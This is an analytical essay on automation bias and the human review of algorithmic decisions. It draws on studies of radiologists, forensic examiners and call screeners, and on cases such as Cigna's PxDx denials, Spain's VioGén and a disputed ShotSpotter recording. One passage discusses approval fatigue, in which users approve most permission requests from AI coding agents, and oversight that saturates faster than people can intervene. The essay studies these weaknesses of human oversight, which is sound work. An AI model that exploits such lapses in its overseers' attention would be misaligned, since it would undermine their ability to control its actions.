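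| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Here too the correct suggestions may have inflated the figures in the first column. But very experienced radiologists presumably don't need help to get more than 45% of ratings right, so at least part of their drop looks like real harm. The effect of the ten correct suggestions at the start is less clear, because all the radiologists saw them and no group began with a less impressive system. The emissions experiment did have such a group and found no effect.

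### Fingerprints and faces

The experiment closest to police work tested fingerprint examiners without their knowledge. When examiners search for a crime-scene print, a computer compares it with a database and lists candidates, starting with the most similar. The examiner then decides whether any match. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, added such lists for 160 crime-scene prints of medium or low quality to the ordinary casework of 23 qualified examiners. They placed the true match at or near the top of some lists and at or near the bottom of others, but most lists had no match. The examiners had to compare every candidate, which came to 55,200 comparisons.

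Overall, examiners missed the true match about as often when it was at the top of the list (26.2%) as when it was at the very bottom (26.3%). The rates in between were somewhat higher, but that could be due to chance. So examiners didn't simply follow the ranking, or they would have missed more matches low on the list. But they spent longer on the true match when it came first, and when they compared prints quickly, they were more likely to miss a match lower down. When they compared more slowly, the effect of position faded. This is good evidence for the attention part of the explanation.

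False identifications were rare, at 49, but they clustered at the top of the lists. Bias may not explain all of this, since a high-ranked wrong candidate can also be the one that looks most like the crime-scene print. Dror and Wertheim therefore looked separately at lists that contained the true match. In those with 20 candidates, examiners made four false identifications, each time choosing the first or second candidate when the true match was further down. Four errors are weak evidence, and the researchers classed 37 of the 49 false identifications as possible clerical errors. In a separate experiment, they altered the computer's similarity scores and found that examiners ignored them.

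Members of the public do seem to notice scores. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches (2025)*, 149 online participants compared a robber's face with three candidates that a facial recognition program had supposedly found. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated each candidate's similarity to the robber from 1 to 7, giving 4.21 to the face scored 98, 3.58 to the one scored 90 and 3.20 to the one scored 84. The scores changed how similar people rated the faces, and perhaps how similar the faces looked to them.

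Participants had no reason to suspect that the scores were random, though, and giving some weight to a program's score is sensible if the program is any good. They may also have been careless. At the end they had to say which of six statements about the candidates were true, and only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes.

Two other face-matching experiments are more informative because the machine's verdict was useful. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, showed people pairs of faces along with the verdict of a simulated recognition system. The verdict improved their accuracy, but they consistently did worse than the system would have done alone. Even when the system's only errors were on pairs that more than 89% of people normally get right, participants often accepted these errors, and they overruled many of its correct verdicts. The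 reviewer in the earlier calculation has to avoid both mistakes.

*Automated face recognition assists with low prevalence face identity mismatches (2024)* used the real output of a system that got every pair right, in a test where only 10% of pairs showed different people. No participant was as accurate as the system. Participants were equally accurate whether they saw its similarity score or only its yes-or-no decision, but with the decision alone they leaned toward calling pairs a match and were overconfident about difficult ones. Adding a person makes the result worse if the machine is more accurate and the person can't tell when it fails, which is roughly the reverse of a common argument for human review.

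### People who ignore the machine

Other experiments have found the opposite of automation bias. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the experiment. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times in a row. The applicants were real people who had earlier done an arithmetic task or a trust game, and the professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had performed well. One group decided alone. Another saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that favored men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told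 participants that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed neither AI very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most participants would have earned more by always following the advice. The researchers call this algorithm aversion and say they didn't observe automation bias.

The AI still influenced their decisions. Professionals deciding alone favored women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favored men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. People overruled a discriminatory system about 45% of the time, too often to be rubber-stamping it, but they still passed on its discrimination because their objections weren't aimed at the discriminatory part. Their review therefore didn't provide the protection that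 human oversight is supposed to provide.

People may also follow advice selectively, when it agrees with what they already believe. Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants were more inclined to follow the generic AI when its preferences matched their own. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this idea in three Dutch experiments on public-sector decisions, published in 2023. They compared an algorithm's advice with the same advice from a human expert and found no extra deference to the algorithm. In one experiment, people did follow advice from either source more when it fit a group stereotype, but a later experiment with civil servants didn't repeat that result. Their comparison suggests that some of what researchers call automation bias is a general readiness to take advice, and that a human colleague's opinion might mislead a reviewer just as much.

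*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks (2025)* counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't find it tested experts on tasks from their own field. Five of the studies that did used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had little reason to care about questions such as whether a stranger would reoffend. Studies that found bias among experts on realistic tasks found much less of it. The survey's subtotals add up to ten rather than nine, so its counts are approximate, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that results from uninterested participants apply to professionals. The mammogram experiment suggests that professionals can still be susceptible.

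### What strengthens or weakens the effect

Experience helps reviewers catch the machine's errors, as the mammogram figures show, but experienced reviewers also gain less from using it. In a study of rare blood diseases, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. So the people the machine helps most are often the least able to tell when it is wrong, which is a problem for any employer that relies on the software to make up for short training.

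Attitudes to AI were the best predictor of performance in the emissions experiment. Workers who had expressed skepticism in a survey a week earlier were more accurate because they missed fewer errors. But more than half of the scored figures were wrong, and skeptics may be less accurate when errors are rare, so it would be rash to hire them on this basis. For example, a skeptic might catch 80% of errors but reject 30% of correct outputs, while a trusting colleague catches 60% and rejects only 10%. With four errors in seven outputs, the skeptic is right 76% of the time and the colleague 73%. With errors in only 5% of outputs, the skeptic is right about 71% of the time and the colleague 89%.

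Ease of checking may matter more than either. Romeo and Conti cite earlier work showing that people trust a system more than they should when its output is harder to verify. In gunshot review, a reviewer can easily replay a two-second clip but often can't tell from it whether the alert is right. Romeo and Conti conclude that explaining how the software reached its answer often makes people more likely to accept the answer without making them more accurate. Technical explanations can even increase misplaced trust among less experienced staff.

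Pointing reviewers to the doubtful outputs may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating based on the average of three other AI models' assessments. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Qazi and colleagues tested both cues together, so the trial doesn't show which one helped. The doctors may also have just switched from following ChatGPT to following the traffic light, which would be an improvement only if the three other models didn't share ChatGPT's mistakes.

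Accountability can reduce the effect too. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students using an automated aid made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for accurate decisions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) also lists accountability, the task and interface design among the conditions that affect automation bias. But the benefit depends on what reviewers are held accountable for. In follow-up interviews, professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines. Scrutiny might well make such people more careful about their employer's priorities, but not necessarily about fairness.

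### From the experiment to a paid shift

None of these experiments tested people who review gunshot alerts for a living, and most used simplified tasks. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that even among doctors, most randomized evidence comes from written cases or other structured exercises. A participant uses the system for an hour or so, while a reviewer may use it for years. Over that time, reviewers could learn which sounds the software misclassifies, but they could also stop listening closely, especially if nobody tells them when they were wrong.

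The experimenters also planted far more errors than a working system should produce. Four of seven figures were wrong in the emissions experiment, three of six recommendations in the trials with doctors, and 12 of 40 mammogram suggestions after the start. Researchers need this many to measure anything with a few dozen people. If errors were rarer, reviewers would have more reason to trust the software and would find the errors harder to spot. On the other hand, professionals might be more alert than laboratory volunteers because they could lose their jobs over a missed shooting. It isn't obvious which difference matters most, so the percentages above can't serve as estimates for a real review center.

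Automation bias is hard to measure on the job because someone has to know what the right decision would have been. *Automation Bias in the AI Act (2025)* raises this problem for European law, which requires human oversight of some AI systems. If people don't agree on what a fair hiring decision would be, it's hard to say whether a machine improperly swayed the person who made it. Whether a sound was a gunshot does have a right answer, but the company seldom learns it.

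Researchers could still test whether the software influences the reviewers without knowing what made each sound. ShotSpotter's reviewers could see the software's confidence rating until June 2022, but not afterward. If the rating had been influencing them, their decisions should have agreed with it less after they stopped seeing it, particularly on ambiguous sounds. Other changes around the same time could also have affected agreement, and less agreement wouldn't prove that the reviewers had become more accurate. But the comparison would provide evidence from paid reviewers handling real alerts, which laboratory studies can't.

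## How workload and procedure produce rubber stamps

The volunteers in the experiments often judged only a handful of cases, while a paid reviewer may judge that many in a minute. If one reviewer gets 2,000 alerts in an eight-hour shift, they have 14.4 seconds for each, or 12.6 seconds if they take an hour of breaks.

Fourteen seconds isn't enough to read through a bank customer's account history. Some cases also take longer than others. Suppose 1,900 of the alerts take ten seconds each and the other 100 take two minutes. The queue then takes 31,000 seconds, and even a reviewer who never takes a break finishes 37 minutes late. The quickest way to catch up is to rush the difficult cases, since skipping one saves as much time as skipping 12 easy ones, but those are the cases in which a second look could have changed the result.

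Alerts also arrive unevenly. If they come in at twice the usual rate for an hour, the reviewer has 7.2 seconds for each. This probably happens to gunshot reviewers on New Year's Eve, when they need to listen especially carefully to tell gunshots from fireworks.

Under this kind of pressure, reviewers can become rubber stamps, approving outputs without examining them closely enough to catch errors. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) include time and resources among the conditions for effective oversight. They warn that a badly designed process can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

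### When disagreeing takes longer

Many review forms need one click to approve an output, but ask for a written reason to reject it. Employers have good grounds for this. The reasons can help engineers fix the software, and having to write one discourages careless overrides. Combined with a fixed workload, though, the form limits how often a reviewer can disagree. If approving takes a seconds, rejecting takes r seconds and the reviewer has an average of T seconds per case, the largest share of outputs they can reject is

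(T − a) / (r − a).

A reviewer who has an average of 14.4 seconds per case, and who needs five seconds to approve an output and 90 seconds to reject one, can reject at most 11% of outputs, or 221 of 2,000. If the software gets 300 wrong, at least 79 errors get through, even if the reviewer recognizes every error within five seconds.

The UK Home Office reportedly has a form of this kind. Its software, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, recommends which cases officials should handle and what to do next. The campaign group Privacy International reported in 2024, from documents it had obtained, that officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. The Home Office replied that the tool follows fixed rules and that a caseworker considers every recommendation on its merits. Both accounts could be true. The form makes accepting a recommendation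 less work than rejecting it, but measuring the effect would require figures on how often caseworkers accept recommendations and how often they should.

Polish job centers recorded how often clerks overrode their profiling software. From 2014, the software sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a profile, so officially the software only advised them. According to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by the digital-rights group Panoptykon Foundation, they changed 0.58% of profiles. Explanations for the low figure include lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland dropped the system in 2019, after its constitutional court objected to the legal basis.

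The 0.58% override rate may understate the clerks' influence. They filled in the questionnaire themselves while interviewing the person, so a clerk who wanted a different profile could adjust an answer, and that would not count as an override.

AI agents that write software or run commands on someone's computer raise a similar problem, because many of them stop to ask for permission. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such approval checkpoints as a way to limit what an agent can do on its own, but also lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene among the ways that systems of agents can fail. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests, and that constant prompts led to approval fatigue.

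The 93% could also mean that most requests are harmless. A coding agent spends much of its time searching files and running tests, which users have little reason to refuse. But when most requests are harmless, a dangerous one is easy to miss. If one in 1,000 requests is dangerous, someone who gets 100 a day sees a dangerous one every ten days on average.

Another Anthropic study from 2026, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped checking each step and started watching for signs of trouble. That may be a better use of their attention, but an interruption can come after the agent has done damage.

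### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The shortest review times come from health insurance. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figures come from internal company documents.

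The doctors used a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis." Software compares the diagnosis on a bill with a list of conditions for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary, and sends mismatches to a doctor. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors didn't see patient records and signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

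At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the two months, which would have taken about 40 hours. Spending five minutes on each would have taken more than 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, so even a conscientious doctor could not have properly reviewed that many claims in two months.

In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It estimated that this would lead it to reject about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor review the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. On those figures, paying more doctors to examine the claims properly would have cost more than rejecting them saved.

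Cigna replied that the press had grossly mischaracterized a simple process for paying doctors faster, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. The company said that PxDx matches codes without algorithms or artificial intelligence and covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said that patients have already received the care before PxDx is used, that most of them pay nothing extra after a denial, and that their doctors can resubmit the claim with a different diagnosis code. Cigna also said that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims. According to the company, the software automatically pays 94% of claims in the process, and a doctor individually reviews the rest, no more than 50 at a time.

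The 94% is the share of claims that the software paid without involving a doctor, so it is compatible with the 1.2 seconds. To measure what the doctors added, we would need to know how many of the remaining 6% they decided to pay after all, and Cigna didn't give that number in its reply.

The doctors' failure to add anything matters mainly if the matching rules are sometimes wrong, and ProPublica's main example suggests they are. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer then read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Someone with the file could catch this error, but one case can't show how often the rules are wrong.

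The doctor who signed the denial rarely hears about such errors. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. So, in the earlier calculation about when checking is worth the effort, an uncaught error has almost no consequences for the reviewer.

Speed, on the other hand, was easy to see, because Cigna's doctors received monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. A later report by the same two news organizations, reposted by the doctors' group PNHP, describes a monthly dashboard that let more than 70 doctors compare their case counts. Three former medical directors said the dashboard made clear that Cigna valued speed. Cigna replied that it doesn't allow its doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation to deny a claim, and that it expects thorough and independent reviews.

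In March 2025, a federal judge let part of a proposed class action over PxDx go ahead, citing Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News. In a court filing later that year, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. The two sides were still taking testimony in August 2026, as their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows, so the allegations about the doctors' reviews remained unproven.

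### Police who can only raise the score

Spanish police officers spend far longer on each case than Cigna's doctors, but they also rarely change the software's result. When a woman reports violence by a current or former partner, an officer fills in a form with 35 risk indicators, such as whether the man used a weapon or has threatened suicide. Software called VioGén adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, which determines how much protection the police provide.

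*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organization Eticas, reports that officers keep the risk level the system assigns in 95% of cases, a figure from a study published in 2014. A decade later, Spanish officials gave The New York Times about the same figure for an investigation that The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

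The current rules, Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), give officers the final decision and let them raise the level if they know of danger signs that the form doesn't cover, but don't let them lower it. The ban on lowering it protects women from an officer who plays down their situation, but an officer who thinks the software has overestimated the danger has to accept its level.

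An officer who raises a woman's risk level makes more work for colleagues who may already be overstretched. She may get regular patrols near her home and, in extreme cases, round-the-clock protection. A police union told The New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. A commander in Seville said that about 20 new cases arrive there every day. Eticas cites a report that officers relied more on the software when the pandemic increased their workload, but had no data on how this affected the women.

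The investigation begins with Lobna Hemid, whose husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in January 2022. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Seven weeks later, her husband killed her. According to a police report, Hemid had been tired during questioning and wanted to go home. Neighbors had heard her scream but told the reporters that the police never interviewed them. An officer who has only the victim's brief answers has little basis for overriding a score calculated from those same answers.

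Later checks can depend on the score too. In 2016, VioGén rated the risk to Stefany González Escarraman as negligible. A judge then refused her a restraining order, citing that rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. The judge was supposed to be an independent check on the police assessment, but used the rating as evidence. In 2020, her family won a verdict against the state for failing to assess the risk and protect her adequately.

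The Interior Ministry defended VioGén to The New York Times, saying that homicide is too rare to predict accurately and that about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007 were killed after an assessment. Government figures also show repeat attacks falling from 40% of cases to 15%. Better policing and new laws could explain some of that fall, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the software or the officers' review.

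Criticism has continued since the ministry introduced a new version, VioGén-2, in 2025. In March 2026, the Madrid regional government asked for a review of the system's risk assessments because three of the last four women killed in the region had a low rating (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). Four cases is a very small sample. The new version also has no "negligible" level, so women who would once have received that rating now count as low risk. We would therefore expect more victims in that group even if the software worked exactly as before.

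### When few overrides are enough

A 95% acceptance rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because the software may usually be right. The Spanish figures allow a rough check. About 83% of active cases had a negligible or low rating in 2024. According to the Interior Ministry, 8% of women with a negligible rating and 14% of those with a low one reported being harmed again. So in between 7% and 12% of all cases, VioGén gave one of the two lowest ratings and the woman later reported more violence. An officer with perfect foresight might have raised the rating in about that many cases. The actual officers changed about 5%, which isn't drastically lower. The override rate doesn't show whether they changed the right ones.

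The acceptance rate also leaves out some of the officers' judgment. For example, an officer has to decide whether the man's jealousy is extreme before the software calculates anything. Officers can also redo the form as often as necessary until they send the case to court, within a 72-hour limit. If new information from a witness changes an answer and the software assigns a higher level, the officer has improved the result without overriding the software.

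To tell careful agreement from a rubber stamp, we have to look separately at the outputs that were wrong. Suppose software makes 100 errors in 2,000 outputs, and two reviewers each reject 100 outputs.

| Reviewer | Errors rejected (of 100) | Correct outputs rejected (of 1,900) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90 | 10 | 5% |
| Rejects at random | 5 | 95 | 5% |

For many systems, nobody knows which outputs were wrong. An employer can still measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting a fair number of known errors in the queue, as with the test sounds for gunshot reviewers. If a reviewer catches eight of ten planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%, while catching 80 of 100 narrows the range to 71% to 87%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If the emissions experiment had tested only swapped digits, the workers would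 have seemed much better at catching errors than they were.

The time per case is easier to collect but harder to interpret. A quick decision can be a good one if the case is obvious, and a slow one may just mean that the reviewer left the file open during a break. Comparing times across cases is more revealing, because a reviewer who spends no longer on ambiguous alerts than on obvious ones probably isn't examining either closely. Logs can also show whether reviewers opened the evidence. For the Cigna doctors, the reported lack of patient records is stronger evidence of a rubber stamp than the 1.2 seconds, because more time with the same list of mismatched codes might not have helped them.

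### Call screeners who overruled wrong scores

A software fault at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally created something close to a planted-error test. The hotline's call screeners take reports of possible abuse or neglect and recommend whether the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk that the child will later be removed from home. Software calculates the score from county records. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

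After the launch, the software miscalculated some of the scores' inputs, so screeners sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones displayed. If the screeners had been rubber stamps, their decisions would have followed the displayed score even when it was wrong.

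Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even in cases where they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They weren't simply ignoring the software, because their decisions had changed after the county introduced it. Few participants in the laboratory experiments managed to use a score this selectively.

The corrected score is itself only a prediction and can be wrong about a particular child. The results show that the screeners' decisions were closer to the corrected score than if they had followed the faulty score they were shown, but not that they made the right decision for each family.

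Several things about the job probably helped. The screeners heard the caller's allegations, which the software didn't use, and could look up the family's records themselves. If a score seemed low for a family with a long history of serious reports, they had a reason to doubt it. They had also screened calls before the county introduced the score, which in most cases was only advice. By contrast, Cigna's doctors reportedly had only a mismatch between two codes to go on, and ShotSpotter's reviewers have only a short clip.

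The study didn't vary these conditions one at a time, so it can't show which mattered most. Separate evidence seems the most likely candidate, and authority and experience would then have helped the screeners act on their doubts. Needing a supervisor's approval evidently didn't stop them from overruling wrong scores, though they might have overruled more without it.

Later research at the same hotline found that screeners kept using their own judgment. Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, examined four years of decisions and interviewed the screeners. If the county had followed the software alone, the disparity between the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have been 20%. With the screeners' decisions, it was 9%. The screeners said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what the software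 couldn't take into account. The findings on accuracy were less clear, so the smaller disparity doesn't prove their decisions were better overall.

Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed workers at the hotline for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, and also found that workers relied on case details that the software lacked. But pressure from the organization influenced how workers used the score, so even at this hotline the override rate reflects more than the screeners' judgment of each case.

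## How re-analysis can be steered toward the prosecution's account

The call screeners in Allegheny County had to decide whether a family needed an investigation, and the caller's story was evidence for that decision. A forensic engineer who re-analyzes gunshot audio only has to determine what the recording contains. If a detective tells the engineer that the suspect fired first, the engineer learns nothing new about the recording but may hear it differently. This is context bias, a change in an expert's finding caused by knowing facts or theories about the case that aren't needed for the task.

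Suppose an officer says that a man shot at her once and that she fired back three times. The gunshot detector reported only three shots, so a detective asks the company to look for a fourth. Because of this request, an engineer examines a faint pop a few seconds before the three shots that nobody would otherwise have checked. The engineer has to decide whether it came from a gun or a car door, and already knows which answer the police expect.

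If the detector had initially reported four shots, the detective would have had no reason to request a re-analysis, even if one of the four was an echo. Defendants can rarely request one in time, because few have a lawyer studying the gunshot data before the sensors delete their audio. So the company tends to correct only the mistakes that contradict the police account.

Everyone in this example can be honest. The officer may also be right, in which case the second review finds a real shot that the system missed. To judge how strong such a finding is as evidence, we need to know how often the same process would report a shot that nobody fired.

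### When only one answer ends the search

Suppose an analyst has a 10% chance of wrongly hearing an extra shot each time they listen to a recording that doesn't contain one. Take 100 such recordings from cases in which the police mistakenly believe there was an extra shot. On the first listen, the analyst hears an extra shot in ten of them. The police accept those ten and ask the analyst to listen again to the other 90, which produces nine more. A third listen to the remaining 81 produces about eight. By then, the analyst has reported a nonexistent shot in about 27 of the 100 cases.

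In general, if a single positive result is enough, the chance of a false finding after n independent listens is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

The chance of a false shot is 27% for three independent listens and 41% for five. Listens are rarely independent, because an analyst who replays the same clip will usually reach the same conclusion. If all three listens agreed every time, the chance would stay at 10%. Using a different analyst, a longer clip or another microphone brings it closer to 27%. Context bias can raise it further. If knowing what the police want raises the chance of a mistake on each listen to 20%, three independent listens produce a false shot 49% of the time.

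Listening again also finds real shots. If the analyst hears a real extra shot 80% of the time, three listens will find it 99% of the time. But the finding is then weaker evidence. With one listen, the analyst is eight times as likely to report an extra shot when there was one as when there wasn't (80% against 10%). With three listens, any of which can count as a positive, that ratio falls to 3.7 (99.2% against 27.1%). For a jury that started at even odds, a reported extra shot would raise the probability that there was one to 89% after one listen, but only to 79% after three. A jury that sees only the final report can't tell how many times the analyst listened.

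Extra listens do harm when the analyst stops as soon as the result fits the prosecution's account. They would help if the analyst counted all of them. An analyst who reported a shot only after hearing it in at least two of three independent listens would catch about 90% of real shots and report a false one less than 3% of the time.

Searching a longer stretch of audio has a similar effect. If microphones on a street pick up one gunshot-like pop a minute on average, the chance of at least one in any given two seconds is about 3%. In 30 seconds, the chance is 39%.

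The police account can help an engineer interpret a recording. If an officer says that someone fired at her, a pop just before her own shots is more likely to be a gunshot than the same pop on a quiet night. But if the engineer relies on her account, the jury may count it twice. Say the jury starts at even odds, and the officer's testimony raises them to 3 to 1. The recording is too unclear to add anything, but the engineer believes the officer and reports a gunshot. If the jurors treat that report as separate evidence that quadruples those odds, they arrive at 12 to 1, or 92%, when the evidence supports only 75%.

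### Fingerprint examiners who changed their minds

In the best-known experiment on context bias, from 2006, Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. A colleague falsely told each examiner that the prints came from a notorious FBI mistake, in which the bureau had matched a print from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an innocent lawyer in Oregon. The examiners had instructions to ignore this story and judge only the prints. Three now said that the prints didn't match, one said that there wasn't enough information to decide, and only one repeated the original finding.

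Five people are a very small sample, and the study had no comparison group that looked at the old prints again without a story. This matters because examiners sometimes change their minds without one. The story was also unusually strong, since it amounted to telling them that the FBI had already got this pair wrong. It pushed them away from a match, whereas a police theory usually pushes toward one.

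Dror and Charlton published another, better-designed experiment that year. Six examiners each looked again at eight pairs of prints from their own past cases. Half of the pairs came with misleading background, such as a suspect's confession or an alibi. The examiners changed four of 24 decisions with this background and two of 24 without it. The difference is in the expected direction, but it could easily be chance. The two changes made without the background are arguably more worrying, because they suggest that the examiners were inconsistent even when nothing was steering them.

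In 2011, Dror and Greg Hampikian did a similar study with DNA from a gang rape case in Georgia. The sample contained DNA from several people, and such mixtures are hard to interpret. The original analysts knew that one of the attackers had named a man as part of a plea deal, and they concluded that they could not exclude that man as a contributor. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts at another laboratory without telling them about the case. Twelve excluded the man, four found the data inconclusive and one agreed with the original conclusion.

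The 17 analysts who worked without the story are a bigger sample, but the finding made with the story came from one laboratory in one case. The two laboratories may also have followed different rules for mixtures. The 17 analysts disagreed with one another, so the data left room for judgment even without a story, as a muffled pop on a street recording probably does. The two studies make context bias plausible in gunshot analysis, but neither tested people who do that work, so they don't show how large the bias is.

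### Silvon Simmons and the fifth shot

A case in Rochester, New York, depended heavily on whether a recording contained four gunshots or five. On the night of April 1, 2016, Officer Joseph Ferrigno followed a car that he associated with a wanted man. Silvon Simmons, a passenger, got out and ran toward a backyard. Ferrigno fired four times and hit him three times. Ferrigno said that Simmons had fired first. Simmons said that he had no gun and hadn't known that the armed man running at him was a police officer. Nobody disputed that Ferrigno fired four shots, so a fifth would have to have come from someone else.

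The other evidence was mixed. Police found a handgun a few feet from where Simmons fell, but the DNA on it was not his. Two civilian witnesses said they heard only four shots.

The ShotSpotter record changed twice, according to *Simmons v. Ferrigno*, a 2023 decision by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York. At first, the system didn't alert the police.

| Stage | Label | Shots | Reason for the result |
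|---|---|---|---|
| First record | Helicopter | 3 | Automatic detection |
| Shortly before 1 a.m. | Multiple gunshots | 4 | Changed "per customer" |
| After a longer search | Multiple gunshots | 5 | Police asked about additional shots |

The first change was clearly right, since the sounds were Ferrigno's four shots and not a helicopter. The police had information that the software lacked, and sharing it with the company corrected a missed event. The fifth sound, about two seconds before the other four, fit Ferrigno's account, but the police had no undisputed fact to check it against.

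It isn't entirely clear what ShotSpotter's staff knew when they searched. According to the district court, an officer named Mark Wiater asked whether someone could "listen to a longer portion for additional shots." A ShotSpotter employee asked him how many shots there had been at "this location," and he didn't answer. But another officer, Robert Wetzel, had emailed the company that night about an "officer-involved shooting." According to a news report in TechDirt's *Man Shot By Cops Claims Shotspotter Found Phantom ‘Gunshot’*, Wetzel testified at the criminal trial that he used a chat session to give ShotSpotter the time, place, possible number of shots and caliber of the weapons. He also said the company told him it had found a fifth shot at his request.

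Both accounts can be true, because they concern different officers. Even if nobody gave a number, Wiater told the company which direction to look in. The count was four, and he asked about additional shots rather than whether four was correct.

Two people may not have found the fifth shot independently. Robert Bresler, the employee who had changed the label, emailed his chief executive a clip with all five sounds on the night of the shooting. Paul Greene, a frequent expert witness for the company, wrote the forensic report a week later and testified that the number became five only after his own analysis. Simmons's lawyers pointed to this inconsistency. If Bresler had already identified the fifth shot, Greene may have been confirming a colleague's conclusion.

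Simmons rejected a plea deal with a 15-year sentence, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. In October 2017, after he had spent more than 18 months in custody, the jury acquitted him of attempted aggravated murder, attempted aggravated assault on a police officer and one weapons charge, but convicted him of possessing a loaded gun. Jurors told Reuters that the conviction was a compromise, according to the same press report.

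Judge Christopher Ciaccio overturned the conviction in February 2018. He decided that the jury should not have heard the recording or Greene's testimony that the sounds were gunshots from that time and place. The Democrat and Chronicle's *Judge tosses conviction of man accused of shooting at cop* (2018) quotes him as saying the case "did not have buttressing evidence." Prosecutors conceded that they couldn't prove possession of a loaded gun without ShotSpotter, and Ciaccio dismissed the charges.

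Ciaccio also found it troubling that the company had deleted the audio from before and after the incident, as its procedures required. That audio could have helped the defense. If it contained a dozen similar pops that nobody thought were gunshots, the one before Ferrigno's shots would look much less significant.

### What the civil courts decided

Simmons sued the city, several officers, ShotSpotter and Greene, alleging among other things that they had conspired to fabricate a gunshot. The district court rejected this claim in 2023 and ruled for ShotSpotter without a trial. It found that the messages showed only that the company had cooperated with an investigation. The unanswered question about how many shots were fired was evidence against a conspiracy, because someone who wanted the company to invent a fifth shot would presumably have said so.

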